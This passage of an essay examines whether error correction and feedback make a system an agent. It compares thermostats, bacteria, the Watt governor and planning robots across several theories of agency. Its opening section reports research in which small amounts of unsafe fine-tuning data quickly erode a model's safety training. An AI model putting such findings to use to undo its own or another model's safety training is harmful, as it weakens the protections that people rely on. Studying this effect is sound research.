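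A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to the relative amounts of data. They treat training as compression, in which a model with limited capacity has to represent several datasets at once. Under their theorem, if a small new dataset takes up some of that capacity, the fit to each old dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. With a thousand times as much pre-training data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. They compare the datasets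 to springs, with the larger one being stiffer. Their explanation doesn't require any part of the model to monitor its behaviour or defend its earlier values. However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

The comparison with a spring is also limited because a stretched spring pulls back when released, whereas a model's weights stay where they are when training stops. In the second experiment, training on bad examples pushed the models back, and the decline could have levelled off because the models had learned those examples. A better test would use new training data that favours neither the safe nor the unsafe behaviour. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless data can also weaken safety training, which gives some support for a real pull. Reversing the sizes of the two datasets would test their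 explanation more directly, since the model should then revert towards its safety training.

Weights can also return through error correction, if the training supplies it. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) studies models trained on school mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. Reinforcement learning then restores their reasoning. The training algorithm is the controller and the model is the plant. The algorithm changes the weights in response to the model's errors, with a reward for correct answers as the reference.

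## Is error correction enough for agency?

Even if an experimenter could always tell a controller, such as the thermostat, from a passive attractor, such as the ball in the bowl, they would still have to decide whether the thermostat is an agent. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this. Four cases show how their views differ: the ball, the thermostat, *E. coli* swimming towards food, and a planner, here a robot that uses a map to search for a route before it moves.

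### Feedback, anticipation and self-maintenance

On the most generous view, feedback is enough for a minimal kind of agency. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a deliberately weak definition of an agent as something that perceives, acts and has a goal of any kind. The definition is meant to cover bacteria, but a thermostat seems to qualify too, since it has a sensor, a heater and a setting. An advantage of this view is that agency can increase by degrees from very simple beginnings.

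Feedback may not even be necessary for agency. A planning robot could follow a complete route to the end without correcting an error, like a Sokoban player in a game without surprises. It would be odd to call the thermostat an agent but not this robot. A defender of the error-correction test could reply that the robot corrects errors while it searches, by comparing imagined routes with the goal, but that feedback is within the robot's model, not between the robot and its surroundings.

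López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think feedback is not enough for agency. On their theory, a system that compensates for disturbances and returns to a viable state may be goal-directed, but an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings based on what might happen later. It must do this through an organisation that it produces and maintains itself. A heating system that uses the weather forecast to start early anticipates the cold, but it fails this second condition because engineers chose what it measures, what it can switch on and what counts as success.

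López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a two-part test for anticipation. The first part checks whether a system's internal state helps predict how well it will fare, after accounting for its present surroundings and reactions. In the second, the experimenter disrupts that internal state and checks whether the system copes worse than after equally damaging interference elsewhere. The motor with integral action could pass both parts if we count staying near zero as faring well. Its running total helps predict where the mass will go while the controller is still adjusting, and erasing the total lets a steady push move the mass.

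López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that no single measure is enough. Another of their measures concerns the parts that link signals to consequences. It is the share of these parts, weighted by importance, that the system itself makes or maintains. The motor and the thermostat both score zero on this measure. So in this theory, engineered controllers differ from organisms mainly in self-production, not in anticipation. Nobody has yet applied the full set of measures to real systems.

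Barandiaran and Rama also appeal to self-maintenance, but they start from the possibility of error. They argue that if a goal were simply an attractor, no system could fail, because whatever state it ended up in would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore consider the whole course of an action. The goal has to shape the action from the start, the system has to compensate for interference or switch to other means, and success or failure has to affect what it does next.

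A thermostat set to 60 °C compensates for an open window, and it would switch the heater off if the room got that warm. But if the heater is too weak, the thermostat leaves it on indefinitely, whereas a person would give up or buy a second heater. Barandiaran and Rama count blind repetition as a sign that behaviour is not goal-directed in their sense. They also think that an artefact's purpose comes from its designers or users, while an organism's comes from its need to keep itself going. Even a thermostat that came together by accident would lack a purpose of its own in this sense, because it would do nothing to maintain itself.

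Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in box A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in box B while the infant watches, but after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A again. The habit of reaching for A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy, so the reach is a mistake, not a change of goal. Barandiaran and Rama say that such infants pursue goals but may lack full intentional agency in that situation, because they can't adequately adjust the competing pulls on their behaviour.

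Self-maintenance is a reasonable condition for agency if the aim is to understand what is special about living things, but it is less useful for predicting what a machine will do. A robot can find its way around obstacles to a charging station or to a cliff edge. Only the first helps it keep running, but an observer needs to know about its planning in both cases.

### Integration and internal structure

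In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) argues that even perfect behaviour can't show that a system is an agent. Her evidence comes from simulated creatures called animats, whose brains were networks of at most eight on-off elements. Blocks fell towards an animat, which had to catch those one unit wide and avoid those three units wide. After 60,000 generations of simulated evolution, 13 of 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of the 13 had brains with feedback connections, while others had only one-way connections from sensors to motors.

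Albantakis compares the two kinds of brain using integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. The measure, $\Phi$, is roughly the information about the system's own past and future states that would be lost by cutting the system in the least damaging way. A network with only one-way connections has $\Phi=0$. Under this theory, it is a collection of switches whose boundary an observer has drawn, while a brain with $\Phi>0$ can be an entity with its own boundary. Albantakis thinks a system needs such a boundary to have goals, and says that even the integrated animats are a long way from having goals.

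The thermostat probably fails this precondition. Its sensor affects the switch and the switch affects the heater, but the heater affects the sensor only through the air in the room. *E. coli* has a loop inside the cell, since the receptors' activity alters the methyl tags and the tags alter the activity. The ball is a less clear case, because its atoms constantly affect one another.

Brains that evolved on a harder task requiring more memory were more integrated, so integration may be an efficient way to build a capable system from few parts. But Albantakis accepts that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task. An experimenter who only watched the animats catch blocks could not tell which had integrated brains.

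The agent-like structure problem suggests a different internal condition, that an agent must have a world model, a search process and some representation of value. The planner has all three. *E. coli*'s tags store information about recent concentrations, but the cell does not compare possible routes, so it fails this condition, as does the thermostat. The condition fits James's contrast between Romeo and the iron filings well, because search explains how Romeo can find a way round an unfamiliar wall.

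### Direction from outside and control from within

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea give error correction no special role. They hold that goal-directed things get their direction from a larger field around them. Polarised light in the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile, and beetles lose their way when researchers block their view of it. On their view, gravity directs a rock down a well in the same sense, so the rock is minimally goal-directed.

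On their account, agency begins when a system contains both the field and the thing that the field guides. A swimmer who heads out to sea to escape noisy children is acting, because the swimmer's wants direct the swimmer's muscles, but being dragged out by a current is not the swimmer's own act. The more levels of such direction a system contains, the more agency it can have, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a human has more than a beetle.

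This has some surprising consequences, which Babcock and McShea accept. *E. coli* has more agency when it wanders without a food gradient than when it follows one, even though the wandering cell will eventually starve. A hurricane has some agency because its rotating winds direct its eye. Babcock and McShea say that one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second, a definition so broad that the slope of a bowl controls the ball. A hurricane could therefore be more of an agent than a thermostat, even though it has no sensor, because a thermostat has little internal structure. The account captures the idea that agents are free from outside direction, but it makes agency a poor guide to whether a system will reach any particular goal.

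The table compares the accounts. "Probably" marks a judgement about a case that the account's authors do not discuss.

| Requirement for agency | Ball | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it checks its progress |
| Self-produced anticipation (López-Díaz and Gershenson) | No | No | Undecided until someone tests it | No, if engineers specify its sensors and goals |
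| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Rama) | No | No | Has norms of its own, but probably lacks the required network of habits | Probably not, if its goals come from its designers |
| Integration, as a precondition (Albantakis) | Unclear | Probably fails | Probably meets it | Depends on its wiring |
| World model, search and values | No | No | No | Yes |
| Internal control (Babcock and McShea) | Negligible | Probably very little | Some | Probably some |

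Only the feedback view counts the thermostat as an agent but not the ball. Yet all these researchers could agree on how a thermostat works, which raises the question of whether its agency is a fact about the thermostat or a choice made by whoever describes it.

### Does the Watt governor represent anything?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to argue that a system can regulate without representing anything. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, he contrasted the governor with a computer that would do the same job in steps, starting with a measurement of the flywheel's speed. Watt's device has no such steps, because a linkage connects its spinning arms directly to the steam valve. Van Gelder thought the mathematics of attractors and stability described the governor better than the language of computation.

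William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's speed. The valve responds to the angle, and this regulates the engine because the angle depends on the speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist this interpretation mainly because every part of the governor acts on the next by force. The same doubt arose about the tuned vibration absorber, whose weight stretches a spring, whereas a computer would read a number.

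It is also unclear what the angle stands in for. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give two equations for an engine running steadily with the arms at an angle $\psi_0$ from the vertical:

$$\cos\psi_0=\frac{G}{k},\qquad n^2\omega_0^2=\frac{g}{l\cos\psi_0}.$$

Here $G$ is the load on the engine, $\omega_0$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms, and $k$ and $n$ are constants of the engine and its gears. Someone who knows the constants can work out the load from the angle using the first equation, or the speed using the second. The angle could therefore stand in for either. (The equations also imply that a load 10% heavier slows the engine by about 5%, so the governor leaves an offset, as a spring does under a steady push.)

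Baltieri and colleagues then describe the governor in terms of active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their observations match their predictions. They treat the arm angle $\psi$ as the governor's observation and $\psi_0$ as the angle it expects. If the expectation is firm enough, the difference between the two leads the imagined agent to change the engine's speed $\omega$ according to

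$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-c\,(\psi-\psi_0),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Newton's laws give an equation of exactly this form for small deviations.

Baltieri and colleagues warn against taking this description literally. The governor behaves as if it were making inferences, but the model exists only for an observer who describes it that way. One could even treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Because almost any system allows a similar description, they doubt that it explains much about minds. The ball can be described this way too, because its potential energy, $\tfrac12kx^2$, has the same form as a squared prediction error. We could say that the ball expects to be at the bottom of the bowl and moves to make this true.

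*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly argues that thermostats are easier to understand as feedback controllers than as devices that predict a constant temperature and fulfil the prediction. On the view in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), the governor *is* a model of its environment for an observer but does not *have* one. We can be justified in saying that a system has a model when this leads to new, testable predictions. Here the two derivations end in the same equation, so describing the governor in terms of inference adds no new predictions, and neither does attributing an unchanging belief to a doorstop.

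### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between descriptions into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physics and predicting it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals that the observer considers, and $M_d$ the corresponding average over devices. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

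$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

They illustrate this with a triangle that moves one cell at a time on a grid with four coloured balloons, and the possible goals are to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses each move using only its last move and the kind of cell in front of it.

For example, suppose the triangle is moving right and continues straight for ten cells. It reaches the red balloon on the tenth move, and the other balloons are directly behind it. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a probability of about 95% that the triangle is an agent. If the red balloon is instead in the fifth cell and the triangle passes through it and keeps going, the probability falls to about 0.1%. A device that always goes straight would explain both paths equally well, but the goal of reaching the red balloon explains only the first.

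Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is better described as a device, because wanting to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since a rule for switching the heater and the goal of staying near the set temperature are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a long list of numbers, but its goal of winning is easy to state. By this criterion the network looks like an agent, even though it would fail a test for search.

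The answer depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. If the possible devices included one that always heads for red things, the path to the red balloon would be weaker evidence of an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' verdict on a thermostat depends on whether one includes the process that created it. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. This need not make agency arbitrary. A train's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame can agree on the speed.

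### Can anyone measure a system's goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that a system's goals cannot be determined from its behaviour or its internal states, so measurements of goal-directedness only show how well a chosen model fits the system.

They first consider measures of how well the pursuit of a goal predicts behaviour. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none, every path is equally good, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. The mouse's goal might also be a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always describe the goal in finer detail. With two competing mice, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

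Looking inside the system has other difficulties. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, and part of a goal may depend on the outside world. For example, a mouse might have learned to look for something yellow without registering that the yellow thing is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

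This experiment is weak evidence that the weights contain no information about the task. One could identify each network's task by running it on examples from both and seeing which it performed better, unless the same solution happened to work for both. The classifiers couldn't identify the task from raw weights, but Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifiers' limitations may explain this. Researchers have had more success with activations. In Sokoban, they could read a network's route from its hidden state and change its moves by editing that state.

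Dennett, whose intentional stance Rajcic and Søgaard cite, thought such patterns could be real even if they depend on an observer. In 1991 he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found the pattern. For example, how well the goal of reaching the red balloon predicts the triangle's moves is not up to the observer, even though the observer chooses which goals to consider.

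Interventions can rule out more descriptions of a system's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and an experiment could answer that question. Replacing the cheese with a yellow block would show whether the mouse was only after something yellow. No finite number of experiments can exclude every description of the goal, but each can exclude some. López-Díaz and Gershenson take the same view of their own theory. Whether a system maintains its own organisation depends on the scale and boundary that researchers choose, but once they have chosen, they can interrupt a process and see whether the system restores it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of several interacting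 agents.

An intervention can even make the switching rule a better description of the thermostat than the agent description. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the switching rule correctly predicts that the thermostat will leave the cooler on, while the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C predicts that it will turn the cooler off. An observer could save the agent description by adding that the thermostat will keep believing that the switch warms the room, however cold it gets. That description fits the behaviour, but it is now longer than the switching rule.
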